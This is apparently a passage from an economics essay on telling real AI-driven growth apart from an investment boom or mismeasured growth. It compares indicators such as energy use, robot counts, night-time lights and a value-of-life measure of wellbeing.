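The opposite error is more likely at present. A data centre uses the same electricity whether its models are used to cure diseases or to produce text that nobody reads. In June 2026, electricity generation was growing slightly faster than its historical average, but total primary energy use was not. Data centres could explain this difference, but so could people replacing petrol cars and gas boilers with electric ones.

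For long-run questions, energy may be more than a cross-check on GDP. Trammell recommends it as a measure of how quickly civilisation uses up the universe's resources, which GDP doesn't track.

### Counting chips and robots

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that once AI can do all human work, output growth could rise towards the growth rate of computing power, which it puts at 20–30% a year. Before then, computing can grow far faster than the economy. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that AI computing in the United States grew by more than 210% a year between 2023 and 2025, while GDP grew at ordinary rates. A count of chips can therefore show how quickly companies are building AI, but not how much useful work it does.

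Counts of general-purpose robots would be more informative. Suppose there are a million robots, each able to do one person's job, and their number doubles every year. After five years there would be 32 million, and the next doubling would add less than 1% to the world's workforce of roughly 3.6 billion. World GDP would barely have changed, even though the robots would outnumber human workers about seven years later.

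The robot count would have to exclude ordinary factory arms, which can't do most jobs. It would also matter who built the robots. If people still did most of that work, a shortage of workers could stop the doubling, whereas robots that built other robots could keep it going. A rising count together with a rising capital share along the supply chain would be a much stronger warning than either alone.

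### Night-time lights as a check on GDP

Economists have used a physical measure to find errors in GDP. Satellites record each country's brightness at night, and people use more light as they build homes, roads and shops. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012), Vernon Henderson, Adam Storeygard and David Weil compared changes in light with changes in GDP and found that a 10% increase in light went with an increase of about 3% in GDP.

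Official figures for the Democratic Republic of the Congo showed its economy shrinking by about 2.6% a year between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, while night-time lights implied growth of about 2.4% a year. In Myanmar, the lights implied growth of about 3% a year, much less than the government reported. For countries with poor statistics, the economists recommended giving the two estimates roughly equal weight, which would put the Congo's growth close to zero.

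Averaging GDP growth with growth estimated from night-time lights works because the two measures' errors have different causes. Clouds and ageing sensors distort the light readings but don't affect a statistics office's price index. If two measures are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error about 30% smaller than that of either one. A ministry that wants good news also can't inflate the light readings. Luis Martínez found in 2022 that autocracies report more GDP growth than democracies for the same increase in light, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their growth by about a third.

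Comparing GDP with night-time light would have helped in interpreting Ireland's 26% growth in 2015, because moving a patent to Dublin can raise GDP without adding any light. The method would work less well for growth driven by AI. If the historical relationship between light and GDP held, 30% growth in GDP would come with about 2.4 times as much light within a year, but software emits no light and robots can work in the dark. A surge in light would therefore support a report of explosive growth, but the report could be correct without one.

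### The value people place on staying alive

All these indicators concern production. In preliminary work from March 2026, Trammell and Jones instead ask how much better people's lives have become. They start from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from the extra pay people require for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,370 to face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they receive $13.7 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses this figure as the value of a statistical life.

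People will pay more to stay alive if their lives get better, but also if an extra dollar means less to them. Trammell and Jones use the interest rate to separate the two:

growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in the value of life + ρ − interest rate

Between 1940 and 2024, the value of life in the United States rose by 6.0% a year in current dollars. With ρ at 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, wellbeing rose by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. A version that assumes the value of life rises in line with income gives a fivefold increase. The usual method, which values only the growth in consumption, gives about a twofold increase.

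The formula doesn't need a price index, so it avoids the problems of quality adjustment and chain-weighting. In principle, it includes new products, free services, clean air and political freedom. It could therefore detect a rise in living standards that GDP missed because spending had shifted to slow-growing new goods.

It could also stay flat while GDP grew explosively. Suppose spending and the value of life both grew by 30% a year, with no inflation and an interest rate of 31%. Growth in wellbeing would be 30% + 1% − 31% = 0%. People would own far more of the same things but get almost no value from the extra.

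The estimates are too rough to warn of explosive growth. An error of one percentage point in the interest rate changes the total gain since 1940 from sevenfold to threefold or sixteenfold. The main series also shows wellbeing falling by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, which is hard to believe. The series joins estimates for each decade up to 1980 to a single recent government figure, so a mismatch between the two sources could explain the decline.

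### Reading the indicators together

A real acceleration, an investment boom and an explosion that GDP misses should leave different patterns.

| | Real acceleration | Investment boom | Growth that GDP misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | Keeps rising well above its old peak | Rises by a few points, then slows | Grows at an ordinary rate |
| Consumption | Rises quickly | Rises little | Looks ordinary, while use of free or new products soars |
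| Energy | Electricity and total energy rise quickly | Mainly electricity rises | Rises quickly if the missing output is physical |
| Robots that build robots | Multiply | Remain rare | Multiply if the missing output is physical |
| Capital share along supply chains | Rises towards 100% | Changes little | Rises if the accounts record the income |
| Real interest rates | Probably rise | May rise as companies borrow | Could move either way |
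| Value-of-life measure | Rises if people want the new output | Changes little | Rises |

If GDP jumps and no other indicator in the table moves, the likely cause is a distortion like Ireland's. Growth that GDP misses is the hardest case to identify, particularly if the missing output is digital. Economists would then have to rely on surveys of what people use and on slow, imprecise estimates of wellbeing.

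The June 2026 readings fit an investment boom best. Information equipment made up a larger share of business equipment and electricity generation had picked up slightly, but productivity growth was ordinary and supply chains were no closer to running without people. The early stages of a real acceleration could look much the same until companies stop increasing their spending on data centres. Growth should then slow if construction had been driving it, and continue if the finished data centres were doing enough useful work.
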